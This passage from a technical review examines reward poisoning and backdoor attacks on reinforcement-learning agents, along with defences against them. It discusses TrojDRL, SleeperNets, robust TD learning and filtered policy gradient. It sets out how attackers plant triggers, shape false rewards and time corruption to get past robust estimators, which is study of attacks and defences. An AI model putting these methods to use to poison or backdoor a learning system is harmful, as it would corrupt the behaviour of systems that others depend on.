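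In that case p starts at ¼. The learner chooses arm 1 and receives a reward of 1, which moves p to ½ at a learning rate of (log 3)/4. In the second round, arm 1 always gives a reward, arm 0 nearly always does, and the learning rate is greater than 1. The table shows the results when the second learning rate is 2 and arm 0 gives a reward 99% of the time. Its last column includes the rare case in which arm 0 gives no reward.

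| First record | Chance of choosing arm 1 next | Final p after a reward from arm 1 | Final p after a reward from arm 0 | Expected final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.502 |
| Removed, replay | 50% | 0.999 | 0.023 | 0.512 |
| Removed, intervention | 25% | 0.999 | 0.023 | 0.268 |

Under replay, removing the success with arm 1 slightly raises the final probability of arm 1. Without that record, p is still ¼ in the second round, so a reward from arm 1 raises the log-odds by 2/¼ = 8 instead of 4, which more than makes up for the lower starting point. A reward from arm 0 lowers them by only 2.7 instead of 4. Under intervention, the lower p also makes the learner less likely to choose arm 1 in the second round. Because the second reward almost entirely determines the final policy, the change in which arm is chosen has a much larger effect than the change in update size,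 and the expected final p falls by almost half.

The example also applies to reward poisoning. The update uses only the product of w and R, so falsifying the record's reward from 1 to 0 has the same effect as removing the record. An attacker who wants to steer the learner away from arm 1 and plans by replay would conclude that falsifying this reward is slightly counterproductive, when it is actually very effective.

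The conditions are extreme, however. A single update takes the learner from indifference to near certainty. The arms are also almost equally good, so the fall in p lowers expected reward by only about 0.002. The proof shows that replay can point in the wrong direction, but not that this is common.

### What a small learning rate guarantees

With smaller steps the two answers converge. For the same kind of bandit over T rounds, Rege assumes that p stays between c and 1 − c and that no learning rate exceeds c/(1 − c). The difference between the influence under intervention and the expected influence under replay is then at most

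[L(T − t)/(16c³)] × η_t × (η_{t+1} + … + η_T)

where L limits how steeply F changes with p. If all the learning rates are equal, the gap is of order η². The direct effect of a record is of order η, so replay becomes accurate as η shrinks.

This holds for a fixed number of rounds. With a constant learning rate, the bound grows with the square of the number of rounds that remain. For c = 0.1 and η = 0.001, it exceeds the largest influence that replay could show when seven or more rounds remain. The true gap may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Successful training also tends to violate the assumption about p, because a learner that has found the better arm eventually chooses it almost every time.

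For other learners, Rege bounds the gap by adding up a contribution from each later round. Each contribution is the product of how much of the original change survives in the parameters, how strongly the data respond to that change, and how much the result depends on which data arrive. This supports a compromise between replay and intervention, in which the data respond to the change for the next few rounds and are fixed after that. The error is the sum of the contributions left out. A short window is enough if later updates damp the change, but the error may grow with every round ignored if they amplify it.

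### Scoring records within one round

Hu and colleagues developed the first attribution method for online RL, which measures a record's effect within a single training round, the shortest useful window. The data are fixed while PPO updates the policy on a buffer, so there is no feedback to account for. The method adapts TracIn, a technique from supervised learning that scores a record by whether a training step on it moves the parameters in a direction that improves some target. The targets were the probability of a given action and an estimate of the return.

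The lowest-scoring transitions had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, Hu and colleagues compared the estimates used in training with averages over many simulated continuations. For many of the most harmful transitions, the estimate had the wrong sign, so training encouraged a poor action or discouraged a good one. The most influential kind of transition also changed during training. When an agent was learning to slow down behind another car, the most influential early transitions were those in which slowing down had seemed beneficial, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential ones came from similar traffic situations. If poisoned records behave similarly, early poison would affect more situations than late poison.

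Removing harmful transitions before each update let agents match standard training in 20–67% fewer rounds, while removing transitions at random made them worse. A false reward also produces a wrong advantage estimate, so such a filter might catch some poison. But the filter calculates its target from the same buffer it filters. Hu and colleagues argue that errors in individual records largely average out in this target. That is plausible for accidental errors, but an attacker can push all the false rewards in one direction, which would shift the target the same way.

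The method does not measure a record's effect in later rounds. Hu and colleagues warn that the errors from ignoring feedback may compound exponentially over rounds, and they acknowledge that their scores do not clearly show what would have happened without the record.

### Measuring the effect over several rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) build on that method in *RL-IF* and give it the interpretation it lacked. They want to estimate RL-LOO, the change in a measure of the final policy if one use of a sample were removed and training, including data collection, then continued from there. This is close to Rege's intervention. Retraining for each sample would be far too slow, so they estimate RL-LOO with a formula, RL-IF.

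The formula follows the difference Δ that the removal makes to the parameters. It starts as (η/b)∇ℓ(z), the step that the sample z would have contributed to a minibatch of b samples with loss ℓ. In later rounds, each update changes it according to

Δ_new = (I − (η/b)H)Δ + BΔ₀

where H is the curvature of the loss summed over the minibatch, I is the identity matrix and Δ₀ is the difference at the start of the current round. The first term is the optimization effect, which describes how the same data would move slightly different parameters. The second is the sampling effect. The matrix B combines the push that each new record gives to the parameters with the change in that record's probability under a different policy. Within the sample's own round the data are already collected, so B is zero. A single backward pass through the training history gives the scores of all the samples.

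To test the scores, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with PPO for two consecutive rounds. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, they retrained 32 times without the subset and let the updated policies collect new data. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, with standard errors.

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
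|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

Following a sample through later updates improved the predictions, but accounting for feedback barely improved them further. However, feedback had little opportunity to affect the results, because with two rounds the changed policy collects data only once and the differences cannot build up. All the correlations are low, so most of the variation in the measured effects remains unexplained.

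The sampling term is incomplete because Liu and colleagues replace the probability of a whole record with the probability of its action in the recorded state. This accounts for a changed policy choosing different actions in the same states, but not for it reaching different states as a result. That second effect leaves a misled agent running a worn machine for hours. The near-identical correlations therefore show that this version of the term adds little over two rounds, which is weaker evidence than if the term had covered feedback in full.

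A theorem by Liu and colleagues supports leaving out the sampling term over longer periods. It bounds the relative error by e^α H^α − 1, where H now stands for the number of later rounds and α depends on the size of the gradients, the learning rate and how sensitive the data are to the policy. For small α, this bound grows only with the logarithm of H. But the theorem assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/h, where h is the number of rounds since the sample. It is derived from a more general bound, which grows exponentially with H if the learning rate is constant. If the sampling term added at most 10% per round, the bound after 50 rounds would be about 116 times the size of the optimization effect.

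The result was different on FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of removing single samples, again over two rounds and with new data. The correlation was 0.687 ± 0.041 with the sampling term and 0.461 ± 0.161 without it. TracIn's was 0.538 ± 0.165. The standard errors are too large to rank the three methods with confidence, but the higher correlation with the sampling term fits the theory. The learning rate was 50 times higher than for the robots, and the loss was much less curved. A diagnostic ratio that combines these with the sensitivity of the data was about 500 times HalfCheetah's and 18,000 times Ant's.

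### RINSE as a filter

Liu and colleagues also turned their scores into a data filter called RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores every sample without the sampling term, and discards the most harmful ones, usually 10%. It then returns to the starting policy and trains again on the rest. RINSE needed over 40% fewer environment interactions than standard PPO on average across six tasks, and fewer than the single-round filter on each task. Ant's best average reward rose from 734 to 1,643, although with a standard error of 409. Scoring and retraining added 62–128% to the computing time per round, which exceeded the time saved on Ant and FrozenLake.

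Measuring a sample's effect over several rounds of training should make it easier to find poison that does damage slowly. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful within one round but proved beneficial after several, and others that looked beneficial at first but proved harmful. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for samples from late in an episode.

But RINSE retrains on data that the unfiltered policy collected, so in Rege's terms it performs replay. If a false reward had led the agent to stop repairing the machine, RINSE could discard that record, but the second round of training would still use the later records of a worn machine running. The agent would collect better data only after the window ended. RINSE also measures harm by the return of the window's final policy, estimated from recorded rewards. If the attacker falsified those too, the filter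 could keep the poisoned records and discard the ones that contradict them.

### When feedback matters to an attacker or a defender

The proofs and measurements suggest that feedback matters little for a single record when the learning rate is low and only a few rounds remain. But poisoning rarely involves a single record, and an attacker who falsifies thousands of rewards in the same direction can change the policy a lot even if each update is small. Neither the small-step theorem nor the removal of random subsets covers that case. Feedback should matter most when the poison keeps the agent from collecting the records that would correct it.

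The two-round measurements also suggest one reason Sun and colleagues' attack could do a lot of damage while ignoring future data. On the walking robots, an attacker would have gained almost nothing by predicting the new data better. Tracing each record's effect through later updates would have helped more, but their attack doesn't do that either. Its main weakness may therefore be that it calculates effects only one update ahead, not that it ignores future data.

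Feedback is probably a greater obstacle for the attacker than for a defender who controls the training. The attacker has to predict what a misled agent will do, while the defender can rerun the training without the suspect records and observe the result. This is intervention in Rege's sense and needs no formula, but it takes so much computation that the defender can test only a few suspects. Liu and colleagues needed 3,200 retraining runs, each only two rounds long, to measure the effects of 100 subsets.

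## Proofs about learning from corrupted, correlated data

If retraining without each suspect record is impractical, a defender can instead choose a learning algorithm that stays accurate when some of the data are false and doesn't need to identify which. Proofs that an algorithm has this property draw on robust statistics. Each proof depends on a contamination model, a set of assumptions about which records an adversary may corrupt and what the adversary knows when corrupting them.

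### Two contamination models

In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each record is false with probability ε, independently of everything else, and the adversary chooses only what the false records contain. In strong contamination, the adversary sees the data first and chooses both which records to falsify, up to a fraction ε of the total, and what they contain.

In a log of 1,000 hours from the workshop machine, 5% contamination means about 50 false rewards under either model. Huber contamination scatters them at random. Under strong contamination, the adversary could put all 50 in one block, or could falsify the reward in nearly every hour in which the machine changes state, since the log contains only about 50 such hours.

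### Ordinary TD learning

Maity and Mitra study policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of each state under a fixed policy. The data come from one long trajectory, and the adversary can corrupt only the rewards, under Huber contamination. The setting includes serial dependence and delayed consequences, but no feedback, because the policy never changes.

The standard algorithm for the task is TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning. It describes each state s by a list of K features φ(s) and estimates the state's value as φ(s)ᵀθ, where θ is a list of weights. After each step it changes the weights by

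α [r + γφ(s′)ᵀθ − φ(s)ᵀθ] φ(s)

where α is the learning rate and s′ the next state. On clean data, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, the weights converge to a solution θ*.

Suppose the adversary replaces the reward in state s with C(s) whenever it can, which happens with probability ε. The average reward in that state becomes (1 − ε)R(s) + εC(s), and TD(0) converges to the solution for these averages. That solution is (1 − ε)θ* + εθ_C, where θ_C is the weight vector TD(0) would learn from the false rewards alone. Nothing limits the size of C(s), so the adversary can make TD(0) converge to any weights, however small ε is.

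Under the repair policy, for example, a sound machine has value 7.63 and a worn one 2.37. An adversary who controls one reward in a thousand can swap these values by recording −999 for a sound machine and 1,000 for a worn one. The average reward then becomes 0 for a sound machine and 1 for a worn one, instead of 1 and 0.

This attack relies on enormous rewards. A defender who knows that real rewards lie between 0 and 1 could reject any outside that range. An adversary who stayed within it could move each average by at most 0.001, and each value by at most 0.01. Maity and Mitra address a harder case, in which the defender knows only limits on the mean and variance of the real rewards, so a very large reward may be real.

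### Median of means on a trajectory

Their defence begins with an estimator for a single average, called RUMEM. It takes N rewards from the trajectory and needs to know ε, the mixing time τ_mix and the acceptable probability of failure δ. It has four steps:

1. Keep every τ-th reward and discard the rest, where τ is τ_mix × log₂(6N/δ), rounded up.
2. Divide the n rewards that remain into L equal buckets.
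3. Average the rewards in each bucket.
4. Return the median of these averages.

Leaving gaps between the retained steps reduces serial dependence. Over a gap of ℓ mixing times, the distance from the long-run distribution falls to at most 2^(−ℓ). With the gap above, the states at the retained steps match an independent sample except with probability δ/6.

Averaging within each bucket reduces ordinary noise, and taking the median of those averages limits the adversary's influence. For example, nine rewards might be split into three buckets: 1, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 0. If the adversary changes the last reward to 900, the overall average rises from 0.67 to 100.67. The bucket averages become 0.67, 0.67 and 300.67, so the median stays at 0.67. RUMEM uses enough buckets that, with high probability, at most one in eight contains a false reward.

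Let ψ be a limit on the size of the mean rewards, and ρ a limit on the standard deviation of their noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, RUMEM's error is at most a constant times

max(ψ, ρ) × [√ε + √((τ/N) ln(N/δ))]

The gap τ appears only in the term that shrinks as N grows. The √ε term remains however long the trajectory is.

### From an average to a value function

A TD(0) update has one part that depends only on the states and another, r φ(s), that depends on the reward. The adversary can corrupt only the reward part, so Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust-TD, replaces r φ(s) with an estimate of its long-run average. It computes this estimate by applying RUMEM to the whole history, one feature at a time.

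RUMEM can fail with a small probability, and when it does its output could be arbitrarily large. Robust-TD therefore resets the estimate to zero if its length exceeds a threshold that tightens over time:

σ₁ + Cσ₁√K [√ε + 2 ln(12KT³) √(τ_mix/t)]

Here t is the current step, T the total number of steps, C the constant from RUMEM's guarantee, and σ₁ the largest of 1, the limit on mean rewards, and ρ. The threshold is loose enough to keep good estimates and tight enough to reject the failures. The algorithm waits for a burn-in period before its first update.

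After T steps, the expected squared error of the weights is at most of the order

G × (τ_mix σ²/T + ε σ₁²), with G = K/(ω²(1 − γ)²)

apart from logarithmic factors and a technical variant of the mixing time. The number σ is the largest of σ₁ and the lengths of the starting and correct weights. The number ω measures how well the trajectory covers the features. If each state has its own feature, ω is the share of time spent in the rarest state.

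Maity and Mitra simulated an environment with 100 states and true rewards between 0 and 5. When they added 100,000 to one reward in a thousand, TD(0) ended up far from the correct weights. Robust-TD came close to them under the same kind of attack, regardless of the size of the false rewards.

### The theorem in numbers

With 100,000 steps, a mixing time of 10, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the gap is 259 steps, so RUMEM keeps 387 rewards. The theorem's formula for L gives 1,591 buckets, which is more than the number of rewards available to fill them.

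The theorem applies only when N is at least 4Lτ. The table uses the constants in Maity and Mitra's proof to compare this minimum with the N at which the guarantee becomes useful. A guarantee is useful here if it beats the trivial estimate of zero, whose error is at most ψ.

| Requirement | Mixing time 10 | Independent rewards (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem applies | 2.16 million steps | 6,240 |
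| The guaranteed error is below max(ψ, ρ) | 32 million steps | 82,000 |

Correlation multiplies the data requirement by about 350, although the mixing time is only 10. By the usual rule for effective sample size, 2.16 million steps are equivalent to roughly 216,000 independent observations, but RUMEM keeps only 7,136 of them. The proof requires thousands of retained rewards to be almost independent all at once, so they must be about 30 mixing times apart. Most of the extra data is therefore needed because of this method of proof, and a better estimator might avoid it.

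The constants are also loose in other ways. Even with unlimited data and ε = 0.001, the proof guarantees only an error below 0.62 × max(ψ, ρ). The proof for Robust-TD also requires ε to be at most 1/192 (about half a percent), although the contamination model allows any ε below one half. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for deciding how much data to collect.

### The error that more data cannot remove

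Maity and Mitra also prove that Huber contamination leaves every algorithm with some error. Their proof uses two environments, each with one state and one action. When ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the reward is 10 in one environment and −10 in the other with a probability of about 0.25%, and otherwise 0 in both.

The adversary can choose the false 1% so that in both environments the learner sees a reward of 10 in 0.5% of steps, −10 in another 0.5%, and 0 in the rest. No algorithm can use such data to tell the environments apart. But the true average rewards are about 0.025 and −0.025, so with γ = 0.9 the true values are 0.25 and −0.25. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.25 in one of the two environments. In general, the unavoidable error is on the order of ρ√ε/(1 − γ).

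These environments have only one state, and each reward is drawn independently, so the error is unavoidable even without serial correlation. In Robust-TD's guarantee, the mixing time multiplies only the term that shrinks with T. Under Huber contamination, correlation therefore increases the amount of data the defender needs but not the order of the error that remains with unlimited data.

Delayed consequences raise the remaining error because a value adds up rewards over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A small bias in the average reward is therefore multiplied by about 10 when γ is 0.9 and by about 100 when it is 0.99.

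The upper and lower bounds match only in their dependence on ε, ρ and γ. Robust-TD's guarantee also gets worse when some states are rare, and Maity and Mitra have no lower bound showing that this is unavoidable. They leave lower bounds that account for correlated sampling to future work.

### An adversary who picks the moment

These results all assume that the adversary can act only at random times. RUMEM's proof treats each retained reward as independently false with probability ε, so that only about a fraction ε of them are false. But RUMEM retains rewards on a predictable schedule, always keeping numbers 1, τ + 1, 2τ + 1 and so on.

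In the example with 2.16 million steps, RUMEM puts the 7,136 rewards it keeps into 1,784 buckets of four. An adversary who falsifies one reward in each of 892 buckets can move the median anywhere. Those 892 rewards are 0.04% of all rewards, less than half of the 0.1% that the theorem tolerates when the corruption is random. Serial dependence weakens the defence against this adversary because RUMEM deals with it by discarding rewards. If the chain mixes more slowly, RUMEM keeps a smaller share of the rewards, and the adversary can succeed by falsifying a smaller share.

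Starting the schedule at a secret random step would help, because the 303 possible schedules have no rewards in common and a budget of 0.1% is enough to take over only two of them.

A contiguous block of false rewards does much less damage. With the same budget, the block would be 2,162 steps long and contain at most eight retained rewards, so it could corrupt at most eight of the 1,784 buckets. The theorem doesn't cover this adversary either, but the block would not ruin the final estimate. A block early in training could still distort Robust-TD's estimates for a while, because false rewards would then make up most of its history.

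In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) let the adversary choose which rounds to corrupt but rule out an early burst of corruption. Under their version of strong contamination, for every t, at most a fraction ε of the first t rounds can be corrupted. With ε = 0.001, the adversary cannot corrupt any of the first 999 rounds.

### Q-learning with and without a trajectory

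The 2024 result avoids correlated data by using a simulator, which supplies an independent next state and reward for every state-action pair in each round. The learner keeps a list of past rewards for each pair and estimates their mean with a trimmed mean. It uses half of the list to set a low and a high cutoff, then averages the other half after moving any value outside the cutoffs to the nearest cutoff. Since this method doesn't skip rewards on a fixed schedule, the adversary has no small set of retained rewards to target. If ε is below 1/16, the remaining error is of order √ε/(1 − γ), even though the adversary picks which rounds to corrupt.

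*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends the approach to a single trajectory, in which the learner sees only one state and action at a time. The paper returns to Huber contamination. The adversary can adapt each false reward to everything that has happened so far, but an independent coin toss decides when it may insert one. The learner again uses only every τ-th sample. As in Robust-TD, correlation multiplies the part of the error that shrinks with more data by √τ and leaves the √ε part unchanged. A fixed policy collects the data, so there is still no feedback.

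This algorithm doesn't need to be given a limit on the size of the rewards, because its threshold grows with time and eventually exceeds the true limit. It still needs to be given the mixing time and an upper limit on ε. It could instead estimate the mixing time from the trajectory, since the adversary cannot alter states in this model.

The guarantee also contains a factor 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. Maity and Mitra attribute this factor to the harm an adversary can do to a pair with little data. But under Huber contamination, only about a share ε of the rewards is corrupted for every pair, including the rarest. Their own lemma limits the effect of corruption on every reward estimate to the same multiple of √ε. If no reward estimate is off by more than e, the resulting values are off by at most e/(1 − γ), so the extra factor may be a weakness of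 the proof.

They also point out that the unavoidable error disappears if real rewards have no noise. The adversary in the lower bound can disguise false rewards only when real ones are noisy. In the workshop example, a sound machine that runs always earns exactly 1, so the median of its recorded rewards is exactly right as long as fewer than half are false.

### Policy gradients, where the learner affects its data

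Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, analyse a learner whose current policy does affect the data it collects. At each step, an adversary sees the true reward and next state, then decides whether to replace them. The adversary can do this at every step of an episode, in up to a share ε of all episodes.

The learner uses natural policy gradient. In each iteration, it fits a linear model to the returns from a fresh batch of episodes, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. Each episode starts from a state and action drawn from a fixed reset distribution and contributes one state-action pair and an estimate of its return. The episodes in a batch are independent, so the fit avoids the correlation between neighbouring steps of a trajectory.

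If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, ordinary natural policy gradient finds a policy whose shortfall is of order √ε. If false rewards can be any size, Zhang and colleagues replace the regression with a robust one that repeatedly discards outlying records. The resulting method, Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG), finds a policy whose shortfall is of order ε^(1/4). Neither method requires knowing ε. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than ε/(2(1 − γ)).

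These guarantees hold despite feedback for two reasons. The learner discards old data after each iteration, so earlier poison can act only through its effect on the current policy. The reset distribution also keeps returning the agent to situations that matter for the best policy. In the workshop, some episodes would still start with a repair of a worn machine, whatever the agent had learned about repairs.

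Zhang and colleagues also analyse a learner that must explore on its own. Even when ε is known and the false rewards are bounded, the guarantee weakens to order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. For ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, while ε^(1/7) is 0.52 before it is multiplied by d². These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might close the gap. But they are consistent with the idea that feedback harms the defender most when poisoning can stop the agent from collecting data that would correct it.

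In experiments on six simulated robot tasks, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, failed completely under the strongest attack, while FPG did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. With a multiplier of 100, TRPO trained a simulated cheetah to run backwards. On the hardest task, multipliers up to 4 did TRPO little harm, which agrees with the theorem for bounded rewards.

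### Fixed datasets and concentrated attacks

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that receives a fixed dataset of independently drawn transitions. An adversary first sees the dataset and can replace any fraction ε of it, including the states and actions. For tasks with H steps and d features, no learner can avoid a loss of order dHε.

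The factor d arises because an adversary can concentrate the attack on one combination of state and action. With 100 combinations, at least one accounts for no more than 1% of the data, so an adversary who controls 0.5% of all records can falsify at least half of the records for that combination. Robust methods in supervised learning have no such dependence on dimension. The disadvantage arises because the learner has to estimate a separate reward for each combination, not because the data are correlated, and it would be the same for 100 slot machines with independent payouts. H accounts for the effect of delayed consequences.

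Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure corruption by its total amount, ζ, instead of the number of corrupted records. With n episodes from the same kind of linear task, corruption adds a loss of order ζd/n. A few large changes therefore count the same as many small ones if they add up to the same amount.

The table compares the assumptions behind the main results. Its last column shows how the guaranteed error depends on ε with unlimited data, leaving out all other factors.

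| Result | Clean data | What the adversary may change | Who picks the records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maity and Mitra, Robust-TD | One trajectory | Rewards | Chance, separately at each step | √ε |
| Maity and Mitra, Q-learning on a trajectory | One trajectory | Rewards | Chance, separately at each step | √ε |
| Maity and Mitra, Q-learning with a simulator | Independent draws for every state and action | Rewards | Adversary, up to a share ε of rounds at any time | √ε |
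| Zhang and colleagues, policy gradient | Independent episodes, one sample from each | Rewards and next states | Adversary, up to a share ε of episodes | √ε if false rewards are bounded, otherwise ε^(1/4) |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline RL | Independent transitions | Whole transitions | Adversary, up to a share ε of transitions | ε if the data cover everything, otherwise √ε |

None of these results covers an adversary who chooses which steps of a single correlated trajectory to corrupt. The proofs for trajectories assume that the corrupted steps are random, and the proofs that let the adversary choose them assume independent samples. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies environments that react to the policy in use, also assumes independent transitions, with Huber contamination. The finding that correlation doesn't raise the unavoidable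 error is therefore proved only for an adversary who cannot exploit the order of the data.

### What an offline learner cannot check

The offline results also show a case where feedback helps the defender. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the dataset doesn't cover every action well, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it is told which kind it has.

Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines. 1% of its records come from machine A, and all of them show a payout of 1. The other 99% come from machine B and show an average payout of 0.5. The data could be clean, in which case A is better. But A might never pay, if an adversary who can alter 1% of the records has falsified all of A's. A learner that does well on clean data has to choose A, so in the corrupted case it earns 0.5 less per play, on average, than it would from B.

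An online learner could settle the question by playing both machines equally often. Half of its records would then come from A, so an adversary with the same 1% budget could falsify only about 2% of A's records. But this depends on good exploration. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, the best guarantee for an online learner without a helpful exploration policy held only when the share of corruption shrank as 1/√T over T steps.

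## Experiments on agents that collect their own data

An online agent's data depart from i.i.d. data in all three ways at once. One of the first backdoor attacks on RL succeeded on such an agent while ignoring nearly all of these departures. It should have failed if they undermined poisoning as the original argument suggests.

### A backdoor that ignores the trajectory

*TrojDRL*, by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, first appeared in 2019 and describes an attack on an agent training on an Atari video game. At regular intervals, regardless of how training is going, the attacker puts a small grey square in the corner of the screen. The attacker also replaces the reward at that step with 1 if the agent takes a chosen target action and −1 if it takes any other. The attacker poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

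In all five games, the trained agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the square was present, and without it they played about as well as clean agents. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an attacker who could change only screens and rewards made the agent lose a life after an average of 27 states when shown the square, compared with 822 for a normal agent shown the same square.

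The false rewards do not depend on what happens after the step. This probably did little to weaken the attack, because one step rarely matters much in these games. A paddle that moves the wrong way can usually move back, so the next state is worth about the same whatever the agent does. A reward of 1 or −1 therefore works much like a label.

Timing mattered more, as the attack on Breakout failed when the attacker poisoned only a block of 20,000 states at the start, middle or end of training. This limits the advantage of contiguous edits, which are harder to spot from the order of the records. One possible explanation is that neighbouring screens look alike, so a block covers fewer distinct situations than the same number of states spread over training. Another is that a block reaches the learner in only a few updates, and the network has time to forget an early one. Kiourti and colleagues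 did not scatter the poison within a single stage of training, which would have helped to separate these explanations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of serial dependence.

They also tried defences designed for classifiers. One sorts the training examples by how the network's last layer responds to them, in the hope that the poisoned ones form a separate group. It failed, and they attribute the failure to the tiny number of poisoned states rather than to correlation. Another defence discards suspicious examples and retrains on the rest. The 2019 version of *TrojDRL* points out that an RL agent would have to collect new data from the environment to retrain, and the environment may still be supplying poisoned data. Retraining is therefore reliable only if the defender has a clean source of new data.

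### When a fixed reward is too small

Fixed rewards can fail when the target action leads to a much worse state than the best action does. Suppose the target action leads to a state worth 30, while the best action leads to a state worth 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the target action loses 0.9 × 20 = 18 in later rewards. A bonus of 5 for the target action doesn't make up for this. Adding a penalty of 5 for every other action still isn't enough, because the bonus and penalty together shift the comparison by only 10.

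Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that fixed rewards are not always enough. Let the false reward be c for the target action and −c for any other. For every c, they construct a task in which the target action earns c and nothing afterwards, while another action earns −c but leads to a state that earns c at every later step. They conclude that the agent prefers the other action if the discount factor γ is above ½, but they leave the first of the later rewards undiscounted. With the usual discounting, the threshold is ⅔, so fixed rewards can still fail.

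In another task, the agent learns the backdoor but also changes its normal behaviour. It earns c each time it meets the trigger and complies, so it takes a slower route to the goal to get more chances to do so. This happens if γ is above 1 − β, where β is the share of states with a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, γ would have to be above 0.995.

The genuine rewards in both tasks are also of size c, so each task depends on the attacker's choice of c. The proof shows that no single c works on every task, but each task may still have some c that works. In the example with the loss of 18, any c above 9 would be enough. But large false rewards can disrupt the rest of the agent's training.

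Rathbun and colleagues' own attack, SleeperNets, subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the false reward. With c = 5, the attacker would record 5 − 27 = −22 for the target action and −5 − 45 = −50 for the best one. The learner then adds the discounted value back, giving 5 and −5, so the target action looks better. The attacker also adjusts the reward of the preceding step so that the agent neither seeks out nor avoids states where the trigger might appear.

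In an idealised version of the attack, the attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy, and the trigger never occurs naturally. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the best policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is optimal for the original task when it isn't. A real attacker has to estimate the values, and with SleeperNets they do so after an episode ends, using the rewards that actually followed.

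### A comparison on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL and BadRL. Like TrojDRL, BadRL uses fixed rewards, but it poisons only the states in which the target action would do the most harm. All three attacks targeted PPO agents and could change only observations and rewards. In the table, each pair of percentages gives the attack's success and the agent's return. Success is the average probability of the target action when the trigger is added to every state of a clean episode. Return is measured without the trigger, relative to an unpoisoned agent's return, and capped at 100%. The budget is the maximum share of states poisoned. Results are averages over three seeds.

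| Task | Budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert (video game) | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
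| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |

TrojDRL's results broadly fit the idea that fixed rewards fail when actions have lasting consequences. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the trading task was easy to attack because the agent can correct a bad position the next day. In the highway task, a wrong merge can cause a collision. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

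Of these experiments, the comparison of SleeperNets with and without the subtraction of later value comes closest to isolating the effect of delayed consequences. On Car Racing with c = 10, and with the same learner and poisoning budget, the attack's success rate was 22% without the subtraction and 100% with it. The subtraction also makes the false rewards larger, but their size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since doubling c from 5 to 10 without the subtraction left the success rate at about 22%. On Breakout and Safety Car, the success rate was 100% with or without the subtraction.

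On Highway Merge, most of SleeperNets' advantage comes from something other than the subtraction. With c = 40 and no subtraction, it still reached 100%, against 57% for TrojDRL with the same c. The two remaining differences are that SleeperNets adjusts the preceding reward and inserts the trigger only after the episode. TrojDRL shows the agent the trigger during the episode, which can change the agent's action and all the states that follow. No run tested these differences separately.

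SleeperNets also needed a minimum amount of poison. On Highway Merge, its success was 95% when it could poison up to 0.25% of states, but only 1% when the limit was 0.1%. The attackers in this comparison poisoned only while success was below 100%, so SleeperNets could stop early on easier tasks. Its poisoning rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task.

An attacker who compensates for later value may have to use very large false rewards, which a defender might detect as outliers. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems from outsiders and working on detection. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduces another class of backdoor attacks, also recommends isolation.

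### A method carried over from supervised learning

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, attacked PPO agents with gradient alignment, a poisoning method from supervised learning. The attacker slightly changes training images so that updates reducing the learner's loss also reduce the attacker's. In this case, the attacker wanted the agent to take a chosen action in one game state that did not occur in training. The attacker changed no rewards or actions but needed access to the network's current parameters.

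On Breakout, changing colour values by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 could induce any of the four actions without lowering the agent's overall performance. Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, was harder to attack. Foley and colleagues altered 25% of the observations by up to 8 per colour value, and the agents took the chosen action in the target state with an average probability of 66–93%. For three of the four actions tried, the average score fell from 1,696 to between 842 and 948. The score did not fall for the fourth, which was close to what a clean agent would do.

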